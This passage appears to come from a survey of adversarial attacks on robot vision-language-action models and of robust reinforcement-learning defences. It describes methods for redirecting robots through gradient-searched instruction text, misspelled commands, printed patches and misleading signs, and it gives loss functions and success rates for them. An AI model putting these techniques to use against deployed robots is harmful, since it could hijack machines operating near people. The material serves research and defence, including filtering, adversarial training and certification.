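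Attacks on VLAs differ in how much of the run they control. The weakest produces one wrong action for one image. A stronger attack keeps producing wrong actions as the images change, which is often enough to make the task fail. The strongest makes the robot complete a different task that the attacker has chosen. (Backdoors and flipped bits in stored weights can also subvert a VLA, but they tamper with its training or its weights.)

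### Wrong actions that persist

Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, added text to the instructions given to OpenVLA, a widely studied open model. They found the text with greedy coordinate gradient, a method first used to make chatbots break their rules. It uses gradients to suggest replacements for pieces of the text, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The added text could make the robot choose a particular low-level action and keep choosing it for many steps.

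Puthumanaillam and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to their own, but point out that repeating an action is different from carrying out a task. To put a bowl on a plate, the arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, in that order. Repetition is more useful to an attacker who only wants to stop the robot. *FreezeVLA* (2025) uses altered images to make the robot stop acting.

### Patches that make the task fail

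An attacker can also place a printed pattern, called a patch, in the camera's view. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume that the attacker has seen only the first frames of a run, which is what "partially observable" means here. They put the patch where the network's attention to the instruction is strongest, then adjust its pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path sharply.

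They tested the attack on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks for a robot arm, using 1,000 runs per set. When they had 30 frames to work from, OpenVLA failed in an average of 81% of runs with the patch. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of runs on the same benchmark without an attack, so the patch probably ruined about three quarters of the runs that would have succeeded.

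Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a fast graphics chip. An attacker who also has to print it would have trouble finishing before the run ends, so a more realistic plan is to film the start of one run and attack a later one.

This method needs the network's attention values and gradients. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the weights of one model to attack others. They argue that a VLA has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patch suppresses the network's response to the real arm and imitates an arm somewhere else, so the robot plans from the wrong starting point.

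They made the patch with an OpenVLA trained on one LIBERO task set and tried it on 11 other models, with 500 runs each. The table shows average failure rates by model family:

| Victims | No patch | Random noise patch | Strongest earlier attack | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other OpenVLA models | 29% | 34% | 96% | 100% |
| Four UniVLA models | 5% | 7% | 18% | 74% |
| Four CronusVLA models | 8% | 10% | 13% | 21% |

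The overall average of 61.6% doesn't show these differences. Earlier attacks distorted the model's output actions, and they transferred poorly because each family encodes actions differently. The UniVLA result supports the idea that imitating an arm avoids this problem, but the CronusVLA result supports it much less. Using several frames at once may protect CronusVLA, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that difference.

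Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attack a robot without access to its model's weights. They optimise the surface pattern of a ball with a 3 cm radius. The pattern consists of 49,152 numbers, so estimating a gradient by nudging each one up and down would take 98,304 trials, each a simulated robot run. They instead nudge all the numbers at once in random directions, which takes only two trials per estimate but gives a much noisier result. The whole search took about a week on one graphics chip.

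Across 13 tasks that use two robot arms, the ball lowered the average success rates of two VLAs, Pi0 and RDT, by between 31.2% and 39.9%. Yang and colleagues report that success rates fell considerably even when the ball was visible to only one of the robot's three cameras.

### Finishing the attacker's task instead

Puthumanaillam and colleagues look for small changes to the wording of a user's command that redirect the whole task. The attacker can change at most 12 characters, and the altered text must still read as the user's command.

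Their search first runs the robot twice from the same starting state, once with the user's instruction and once with the attacker's task stated openly. For each image from these runs, it records which actions the model would choose under each of the two instructions. It then generates up to 512 altered instructions, discards those that break the rules and scores the rest mainly by

$$\max\{0,\; d_t - d_b + 0.05\}$$

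Here $d_t$ is the distance between the actions that the altered text produces and the actions for the attacker's task, and $d_b$ is the distance between those same produced actions and the actions for the user's task. A score of zero means the robot's actions are clearly closer to the attacker's task than to the user's.

The search then tests up to 16 of the best candidates in full robot runs. It adds images from some of these runs to its collection, records the model's actions on them for both tasks, and repeats the process up to eight times. When an altered instruction works, the search undoes any changes that aren't needed.

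On LIBERO, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of eligible cases for seven of nine VLAs, with a high of 97.5% for π0.5. The other two were Octo at 88.6% and VLA-0 at 82.8%. The median successful change was between 2.4 and 5.4 characters, depending on the model.

OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 69.4% of cases when directly instructed to do it, and only those cases were eligible for the attack, so the attack worked in at most about 64% of all cases for that model. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also tested each altered instruction in the same simulated scene, and from the same starting state, in which the search had found it. The rates therefore measure how often a redirecting instruction exists for a known scene, not how often the same instruction would still work after someone had moved the bowl.

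To find out how the altered text works, they replaced some of π0.5's internal activations with those from a run on the correct spelling. Replacing the activations for the misspelled destination word removed the tendency to start on the attacker's task, but replacing those for ordinary words in the command had little effect.

One possible reason for the weakness is narrow training. The simulated robots used models fine-tuned on LIBERO, and the real ones learned 20 tasks, each with one fixed wording. Such training doesn't teach a model that a misspelled destination is still the same destination. Puthumanaillam and colleagues left out varied wordings to avoid training on the kind of text they were going to test, so it remains unclear how much training on varied wordings would help.

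### Why recorded frames mislead an attacker

As the tracking bound showed, the errors that matter are those in the states the attacked robot reaches. An attacker could save effort by tuning the text or patch on recorded images, but a recording of a normal run doesn't contain those states. A recording of the attacker's task has the same problem, because the attacked robot won't follow the recorded path exactly.

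Puthumanaillam and colleagues compared three attacks on π0.5 with LIBERO-Goal, one of the four task sets. Random acceptable changes redirected the robot in 11.7% of cases, a search on fixed images in 54.8%, and the full method in 95.1%. Another table in the paper gives 97.9% for the same model and task set. The paper also reports that the full method needs only 41.6 model queries per success. This figure is doubtful because, by the paper's own counting rules, the first two runs and the recording of actions for their images should already take more queries than that.

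Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, found the same problem with altered images. Their attacker knows the model's weights and does not change the instruction. In one scene, three perturbations tuned on recorded frames brought the model's actions on those frames closer to the attacker's target than their new method, TRACO, did, but all three failed when the robot ran.

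A low average error can also hide a single mistake that makes the whole task fail. If the gripper closes next to the bowl, the robot won't move the bowl to the plate, even if it then performs the placing motion perfectly.

TRACO therefore runs the robot under the current perturbation. For the states it reaches, the method asks the unattacked model what it would do if it had the attacker's instruction, and then adjusts the perturbation to produce those actions. It also compares the gripper's path with a successful run of the attacker's task, and finds the last checkpoint before the two first differ by more than 4 cm. The adjustment minimises

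$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(F^2 + P^2\right)$$

where $F$ is the average mismatch in actions at that checkpoint and $P$ is the average at the checkpoints before it. The $P$ term is needed because the same perturbation covers the camera image throughout the run, so a change that fixes the grasp could spoil the approach.

In simulation, Ye and colleagues tested five models on five pairs of tasks. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value across the whole image, TRACO had a success rate of 85.2%, compared with 46.9% for an attack tuned on recordings. In layouts that the attacker had not used, TRACO's rate was 75.9% and the other attack's was 43.2%. On the model for which they measured time, TRACO took about 89 minutes per task, compared with 396 for the other attack.

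The gain was much smaller for patches covering about 3.5% of the image, from 46.6% to 53.5%, and TRACO's patch did worse than the older one on one of the five models. Closed-loop tuning clearly helps when the attacker can change every pixel, but the evidence for small patches is mixed.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues keep images from earlier rounds, but when Ye and colleagues tried this without the checkpoints, their attack's success rate fell from 58.4% to 36.4%. The old images probably hurt TRACO because it keeps adjusting one perturbation, and images from abandoned versions push it towards behaviour that is no longer needed. The text search probably avoids this problem because it uses its images only to choose which candidates to run.

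### Signs that the robot reads as commands

An attacker can also put signs with misleading text in front of the camera. *CHAI* (2025) uses such signs to hijack systems in which a large vision-language model interprets the scene and decides what to do. Its tests include drone landing, driving, aerial tracking and a real robotic vehicle.

A sign of this kind works because the model responds to the meaning of its words. Unlike most patches, the sign also makes sense to people, but they may not realise that a machine will follow it. The systems in *CHAI* make decisions in language, so the attack doesn't show that a VLA trained to output motor commands would follow a sign in the same way.

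### From simulation to real robots

Wang and colleagues mounted a printed patch, 18 cm square, facing the camera above a real robot arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per task and condition. They did not test an ordinary picture of the same size for comparison. In Fu and colleagues' simulations, a patch of random noise raised one OpenVLA model's failure rate from 16% to 26.8%, so part of the effect on the real arm may come from having any unfamiliar object in view.

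Redirecting a real robot with a patch was harder. Ye and colleagues tried to make an arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee by putting a printed patch on a wall. TRACO's patch succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, and the older attack's patch succeeded in 4 of 15. Both patches can therefore redirect a robot outside simulation, but 15 trials each are too few to show which works better. If they were equally effective, TRACO's would still lead by at least this much about 13% of the time.

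Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested altered instructions on a small arm with three VLAs, using 15 trials per condition and shifting the objects by up to about 3 cm between trials. They report that success at the user's task collapsed. They had searched for the altered text on the physical robot, with someone resetting the scene between runs. An outsider could rarely do this. Yang and colleagues made their ball in simulation and report a "sim-to-real transfer rate" of 81.4% to 82.2% on a real two-armed robot, which can't be compared directly with the success rates above.

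Attackers without the victim's weights can still do a lot if they can query the model, as the altered instructions and the ball show. If they can't query it either, they have to develop the attack on another model, and then causing failure is much easier than redirecting the task. A robot can fail to pick up an apple in many ways, and few of them involve picking up the orange instead. Fu and colleagues' patch made UniVLA models fail in 74% of runs. Ye and colleagues' redirecting patches worked in at most 12% of runs, even though the target was only a variant of the model they were made for.

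### Filtering the text and the image

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested programs that clean up the instruction before π0.5 receives it. They repeated the attacker's search with each defence in place, so the attacker was adaptive. The middle column gives the success rate on normal tasks as a share of the rate without a defence.

| Defence | Normal success kept | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
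| Convert unusual characters to standard ones | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Remove extra spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replace with the closest command on a fixed list | 94.2% | 7.4% |

The last result follows partly from the test's design. An altered instruction counts as acceptable only if its closest match among the valid commands is the one the user meant. The defence uses the same kind of matching and gives the robot the closest command, so it should undo almost every acceptable attack. The defence still makes sense for a robot with a few fixed jobs. A robot meant to follow open-ended requests would become much less useful, because a request to put a cup beside a plate might become a command to put it on the plate.

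Cleaning up the written instructions does nothing against a patch or a sign in the camera's view. Wang and colleagues tried filtering the camera images, but the average attack success rate was still 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring, compared with 81.0% without a defence. They don't report how these filters affect performance on normal tasks.

Rewording the instruction can disrupt an attack through the camera. Ye and colleagues kept each perturbation fixed and paraphrased the user's command. On InstructVLA, a model that reasons in words before it acts, the success rate of their strongest patch attack fell from 72.8% to 19.6%. But the success rate of whole-image perturbations on the five models fell only from 85.2% to 81.2%. Each perturbation was tuned to a single wording, and an attacker who expected paraphrases could tune it to several.

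## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations

Besides using filters and detectors to repair or reject a policy's inputs, a designer can train the policy itself to act well when its readings are slightly wrong. Attack-driven methods do this by attacking the agent while it learns. Regularisation methods add to the training objective a penalty that grows with how easily a false reading can disturb the policy.

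### Why the defender has the harder problem

The attacker sees the true state and faces a fixed policy, so finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The defender has neither advantage, because its policy sees only the perturbed observations and the attacker can choose the worst ones for whatever policy the defender settles on.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has only three states, arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move on to the next one. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and 1 for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100. The attacker can report any of the three states, whatever the true one is. (The paper's printed list of rewards contradicts its description, but this version reproduces every return it gives.)

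The table shows returns under the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues give the first four rows, and the last follows from the same equations.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with a 10% chance | 61 | 66 | 63 |

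Without an attack, the first policy earns 100 from every state. The attacker reduces this to 0 by reporting state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in any other state, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The other four policies don't use the reported state, so the attacker can't affect them.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one, but that isn't true here. Of the eight deterministic policies, six choose actions based on the readings and earn nothing. The other two are "always stay" and "always move", and neither does as well as the coin toss from every state.

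No memoryless policy is best from every state either. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, because "always stay" does, so it would have to stay whenever it is in one of them. But the attacker can make those states look like state 1, so the policy would also have to stay when it observes state 1. It would then earn nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50.

The designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter. If all three are equally likely, "always stay" averages 67, more than any other row. If the worst start matters most, moving with 10% probability is about the best a memoryless policy can do.

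Memory helps even though these readings carry no information. An agent that picks 0, 1 or 2 at random at the start, moves that many times and then stays put averages about 66 from every state, which no memoryless policy can match from state 1. An agent that also sees its own rewards can do far better by staying once. If it gets no reward, it must be in state 1, so it moves once and then stays. Its return is 99 from state 1 and 100 from the others.

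*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tests whether memory helps an agent on its small grid with traps. If the attacker's strategy is fixed, each false reading gives some information about the true state, and a series of readings gives more. The agent's task is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A standard solver found a controller with eight memory states that got close to the perfect reward, although the same attack had repeatedly sent the memoryless agent into a trap. However, the solver was given the attacker's strategy, and a new attacker could choose readings that mislead this controller. Exact solvers also can't handle problems the size of a simulated robot.

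### Training on attacked runs

Zhang and colleagues found that the obvious defence, adversarial training as used in image classification, greatly reduced the normal returns of PPO agents when they attacked the agents' observations during training. Hopper's return without an attack was 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 after training with half the steps attacked, and 6 after training with every step attacked. The two-legged Walker2d fell from 4,620 to −11 with half the steps attacked, and a simulated humanoid fell from 5,271 to 234. On Pong, a DQN agent trained with half its frames attacked scored 10 without an attack, down from 21, and still scored −21 with one.

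Some of this damage may come from training against false readings with a low state value $V$, which, as explained earlier, don't necessarily cause bad actions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, largely by the same people, also trained agents against a critic-based attack, and its typical Hopper agent kept a normal return of 2,755. Such training therefore doesn't always reduce the normal return as far as 174. But the strongest attack cut that agent's return to 291, compared with 636 for an agent with no defence, so the training made the agent less robust on this task.

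Adversarial training needs an attack of suitable strength. A policy trained against a weak attack learns to resist only that attack. If the attack is impossible to overcome, the agent gets no useful feedback, whereas a classifier under attack still receives the correct label after every mistake.

### Attackers that learn with the agent

An attacker that learns can adapt as the agent improves. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) trains an agent and an attacker together. The attacker applies forces to the true system, such as pushes on a cart and pole, and the aim is a controller that copes with changes in mass, length or friction. The agent still sees accurate readings, so it gets no practice with false ones, and against a fixed attacker it has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve.

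Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applies the idea to observations. It freezes the attacker and trains the agent on runs with the attacker's false readings. Then it freezes the agent, trains the attacker using the SA-RL method described earlier, and repeats. The agent has to learn from the false readings, because using the true states in its updates led to worse performance.

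The table gives the normal return followed by the return under the worst of six kinds of attack. Each entry is for the agent with median robustness among 21. The versions with memory use an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. "SA penalty" is Zhang and colleagues' penalty on how far a false reading can shift the action.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
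|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| SA penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

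The paper says that ATLA without memory beats the SA penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in its table the penalty does better on both. ATLA beats the penalty on those two tasks when the agent has memory. Memory without attack training isn't enough to make an agent robust, since undefended LSTM agents fell to −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah.

The combination does best under attack on all four tasks, probably because the two methods address different weaknesses. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes, while ATLA teaches the agent to avoid situations where a small mistake is disastrous. Strengthening the penalty can't replace ATLA. With the largest penalty tried on Hopper, the normal return dropped to 1,436, and no penalty setting reached the robustness of the ATLA agents with memory.

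ATLA's main drawback is the extra computation it requires. These experiments used one round of attacker training for each round of agent training, which roughly doubles the simulation needed. An agent that withstands the attackers it trained against can also still lose to a new one, as happened when Go programs were repeatedly retrained.

### Keeping the task possible

ATLA's attacker uses the same perturbation budget everywhere, including on the narrow bridge where Schott and colleagues pointed out that no policy could cope. Their reward-preserving attacks, published in January 2026, scale the attack to what the agent could still achieve. An attack $\xi$ preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if, for every state and action,

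$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $Q_\xi$ is the best expected return a policy adapted to the attack could get, $Q_{\text{clean}}$ is the best return without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best return against the strongest attack within the budget.

Suppose crossing the bridge gives a return of 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, while taking a detour gives 90 and 60. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the most harmful attack the rule allows reduces the returns to 68 for the bridge and 78 for the detour, so the agent learns to take the detour. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the returns are 92 and 87, so the agent learns to cross the bridge. In general, the agent switches to the safer route when doing so raises the worst-case return by more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the amount it lowers the normal return.

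Nobody can compute these values exactly for a simulated robot, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the best possible policy. They train a critic to predict the copy's return under attacks of different sizes. At each step, they use the critic to compare 40 sizes and find the largest that still preserves enough reward. They then choose the attack's size at random, usually below this limit but sometimes above it, so that the critic also trains on stronger attacks. They take the attack's direction from an existing gradient method.

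The method was tested on HalfCheetah by fine-tuning an already trained agent for 30 million steps. Agents that trained against attacks of one fixed size were robust to that size but not to much larger or smaller ones. Agents that trained against random sizes were robust to a wider range. The reward-preserving version with $\alpha = 0.6$ had higher returns than both at every attack size tested, and without an attack. This is promising, but the experiments cover only one task, three training runs per setting and attacks on observations. The method also must train and keep updating extra critics, which can give bad attack sizes when the agent reaches unfamiliar states.

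### From shifted actions to lost return

Regularisation is based on the idea that an attack on observations can do harm only by changing the policy's actions. Let $D(s)$ be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that an allowed false observation can cause in state $s$. We measure this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes and ranges from 0 to 1.

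Now imagine an attacked run and an unattacked run that start in the same state and have the same luck. While both are in state $s$, we can match their random choices so that they take different actions with probability at most $D(s)$. Until the first difference, the runs are identical. If it comes at step $t$, the attacked run can lose at most $2R_{\max}$ per step from then on, for a discounted total of $\gamma^t \cdot 2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by the probability of a first difference at each step and adding up gives

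$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s)\right]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the normal expected return and $J(\pi_{\text{wc}})$ the return under the strongest attack. The average is over the states that the unattacked policy visits, with later ones discounted.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a different proof of this version. They also found that Zhang and colleagues' original bound mistakenly omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term. The correction is small at $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the constant from about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$ to $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$.

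Either constant is far too large for a useful guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns lie between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound reaches $200R_{\max}$ when the average shift is 1%, so it is uninformative for shifts of 1% or more.

Better algebra can't tighten the bound, because some systems are this fragile. Suppose the right action in a task earns $R_{\max}$ at every step, but a single wrong one means $-R_{\max}$ at every step from then on. If an attack causes a wrong action 1% of the time, the agent loses about half of the largest possible amount. A guarantee that uses only the size of the shift has to cover this task, even though a real controller may correct a wrong action at the next step. The bound therefore justifies keeping shifts small during training, but it doesn't show that a trained policy is safe.

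### Three penalties

Regularised training minimises

$$L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{robust}}$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues' SA penalty follows directly from the bound. For a PPO policy with average action $\mu(s)$ and random variation $\Sigma$, it is

$$L_{\text{SA}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\right)$$

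The penalty uses the same maximum that the maximal action difference attack searches for, so it trains the policy against that attack without running it in the simulator. A DQN policy has no average action to keep steady, so its penalty applies to any allowed reading that brings another action's $Q$ estimate close to that of the preferred action.

The SA penalty treats every shift alike, including a switch between two equally good actions. RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, takes the quality of the actions into account. PPO compares each action with the policy's average in that state. The difference is called the advantage:

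$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. RADIAL does the same with pessimistic probabilities. If the attacker could move a good action's probability anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, RADIAL uses 0.5. For a bad action, it uses the highest probability the attacker could cause. Shifts in probability between actions with nearly the same value then have almost no effect on the loss.

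RADIAL's advantage still assumes that the attack stops after the current step. WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, uses a worst-case action value instead:

$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some allowed false reading could make the policy take in the next state. An extra term in the loss favours actions with a high $Q_{\text{wc}}$. In the earlier example, the robot's route along a ledge is worth 99 unless a second false reading makes it step off. The ledge's ordinary $Q$ is nearly as high as the usual route's, but its $Q_{\text{wc}}$ includes the fall, so WocaR-RL steers the robot away from the ledge. WocaR-RL learns $Q_{\text{wc}}$ entirely from runs without attacks.

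### Bounding what a network can output

All three methods require an estimate of how far the policy's output can move when its input changes within the budget. A gradient search may miss the input that moves the output furthest. The alternative is to compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain every possible output.

For example, suppose a small network receives one reading $x$, which the attacker can place anywhere between −1 and 1. One unit outputs $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and a second unit does the same with $-x$. The network adds the two outputs, so its true output is $|x|$, which lies between 0 and 1.

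The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This range is safe but twice as wide as necessary, because the two units can't both be at their maximum at once. Convex relaxation keeps track of how both depend on $x$. Between −1 and 1, the first unit never exceeds the line $(1+x)/2$, and the second never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. These lines add up to 1, which is the correct upper limit for the sum. Software can repeat these steps layer by layer through a large network, although the limits usually get looser along the way.

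Zhang and colleagues report that an efficient version of the method computes the limits in a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network. They compared this approach with a gradient search that adds random noise. On Hopper, Walker2d and the humanoid, agents trained with the search had higher returns under the strongest of five attacks than agents trained with the limits. On the humanoid, the return was 6,074 with the search, 4,690 with the limits and 884 with no defence. A loose limit may penalise shifts that no real attack could cause. The limits take a lot of computation for LSTM policies, so the combined method in the ATLA table used a two-step search.

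The SA penalty doesn't always reduce normal performance. In the same experiments, the humanoid's normal return rose from 5,271 to at least 6,401. But in the ATLA comparison, the penalty cut HalfCheetah's normal return by about half, from 7,117 to 3,632.

### Setting the weight automatically

Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR-RL usually makes agents more robust, and Andam and colleagues try to explain why. Their bound for RADIAL is

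$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A(s, a_{\text{wc}})\right] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s)\right]$$

where $a_{\text{wc}}$ is an action that the policy takes under attack. The first term is what RADIAL minimises. It estimates the harm that the attacked actions would do in states from the unattacked run. The second allows for the fact that an attacked agent drifts into other states, and it shrinks with the SA penalty. This is a good reason to combine the two.

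Their bound for WocaR-RL is less informative:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\right] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(s)\right]$$

Here $A_{\text{wc}}$ is the advantage computed from worst-case values, and the action comes from the unattacked policy. By a standard identity, the first term on the right equals the negative of the gap on the left. Moving that term to the left and dividing by two gives exactly the SA bound. WocaR-RL and the SA penalty may still work well together, but this inequality gives no reason to expect so beyond the SA bound itself.

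Andam and colleagues also replace the fixed weight $\lambda$, which designers normally find by training many agents with different values. They maximise the normal return subject to a limit on the loss under attack, for example 20% of the normal return. After each batch of runs, they update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \Delta)\right)$$

where $C$ is the estimated bound on the loss, $\Delta$ is the limit and $\nu$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy violates the limit and falls once it complies. The methods are called RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use the bounds above, while RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return never get worse from one update to the next.

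In practice, the 20% limit is another setting to tune, not a guarantee. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the SA bound would allow an average shift of no more than 0.1%, even for a policy with the highest possible return. The program also estimates the largest reward from recent runs and omits the part of the bound that covers changes between successive policies. Of the three values tested, 20% gave the most consistent results, and some agents did much worse under attack at 10% and 50%.

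The table shows the average training time for two million steps and the normal returns of the agents that Andam and colleagues selected, mainly for their performance under attack. They give no figures for PPO without a defence.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 | 3,555 | 6,129 | 2.2 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 3,487 | 3,114 | 2.4 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 3,317 | 6,403 | 2.5 |
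| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 2,877 | 4,588 | 2.5 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 | 3,147 | 4,800 | 2.8 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 2,276 | 5,763 | 2.5 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 2,617 | 5,585 | 3.0 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 2,782 | 4,434 | 3.2 |

Setting the weight automatically adds little training time compared with the many runs needed to find a fixed one. Its effect on normal returns varies a lot. RaC-SA's return on Hopper is 36% below that of the plain SA penalty, while RaC-Radial's return is higher than plain RADIAL's by 46% on HalfCheetah and 79% on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 attackers and found that adding the SA penalty improved RADIAL and WocaR-RL under every kind of attack.

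### Attack training and penalties together

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines attacked observations with the SA penalty for a team of four robots. The robots share one policy on an 8-by-8 grid, and each sees only the squares around it. The share of robots that reach their goals falls from 95.8% without an attack to 2.5% under the worst of 21 attack settings, because one robot's wrong step blocks the others.

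Ahmed computes the training attacks on a frozen copy of an ordinary policy. When the attacks were instead computed on the policy being trained, its actions lost almost all their randomness within a few iterations, so it could explore little. The SA penalty starts at zero and grows later so that the robots learn the task first. Ahmed also keeps the version of the policy that performs best under attack on separate test maps, rather than the one with the highest normal reward.

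The first training step raised success in the worst attack setting to 59.2%, compared with 96.7% without an attack. A second step, which rewarded the policy for keeping its preferred action under random noise, raised success in the worst setting to 77.5%, while success without an attack fell to 95.0%. Averaged over all attack settings, the second step raised success by only 2.4 percentage points.

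On this grid, rounding each observed value to the nearest whole number would be a much simpler defence against the gradient attacks. It would remove them completely, because every true value is 0 or 1 and the attacks change each value by at most 0.2. Ahmed deliberately omits such preprocessing to study training alone, but a designer should check whether known facts about the sensor can undo an attack before training a policy to withstand it.

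### Adapting during a run and limiting regret

A policy can also change its behaviour once an attack has begun. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* uses a master agent that monitors for an adversary and switches between several sub-policies. Ordinary performance suffers less because the agent needs to act cautiously only under attack. But the designer has to train and store several policies, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the method doesn't address how to make an individual policy robust.

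Switching also takes time. In the three-state problem, the agent that watches its rewards wastes at most one step and loses 1 out of 100 in reward. When a cart's pole is about to fall, one wasted step may be enough to let it fall. An attacker who knows the switching rule can also change tactics whenever the agent adapts, so the agent is always responding to the previous attack. LSTM policies like ATLA's adapt similarly through their memory and have the same difficulty if an attacker behaves differently from those in training.

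Minimizing a policy's largest regret is another way to avoid excessive caution. Regret is usually defined as the gap between a policy's return and that of the best policy for the same situation. Suppose one policy has a return of 50 under a mild attack and 20 under a severe one, while another has 100 and 18. If the best possible returns are 100 and 20, the first policy has the higher worst-case return, but its largest regret is 50, compared with 2 for the second. A designer who considers only the worst case would choose the first policy, giving up half the possible return under the mild attack to gain 2 under the severe one.

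*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* trains policies to keep their largest regret small. Calculating regret exactly requires finding the best policy for every possible attack, which would take too much computation on complex tasks, so practical methods have to approximate it. Regret is also a poor measure of absolute safety because it only compares a policy with the best one under the same attack. If a severe attack would make even the best policy fall, a policy that falls just as quickly has no regret.

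## Guarantees on actions and on total reward

The returns in the previous section come from the strongest attacks tried, and a better attack could lower them. A certificate is a proven bound that holds for every attack within a stated budget. An action certificate guarantees that no false reading within the budget can change the policy's action in a given state. A reward certificate guarantees that the return, usually its average over many runs, stays above some number.

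### Why certifying most actions is not enough

Action certificates use the same output bounds that some training methods use. For a DQN policy, software computes a lower bound on the preferred action's $Q$ over all allowed readings, and an upper bound on the $Q$ of each other action. If the lower bound is larger than all the upper bounds, no allowed reading can change the action. Zhang and colleagues report the action certification rate, the share of steps at which this check succeeds, for DQN agents trained with their SA penalty.

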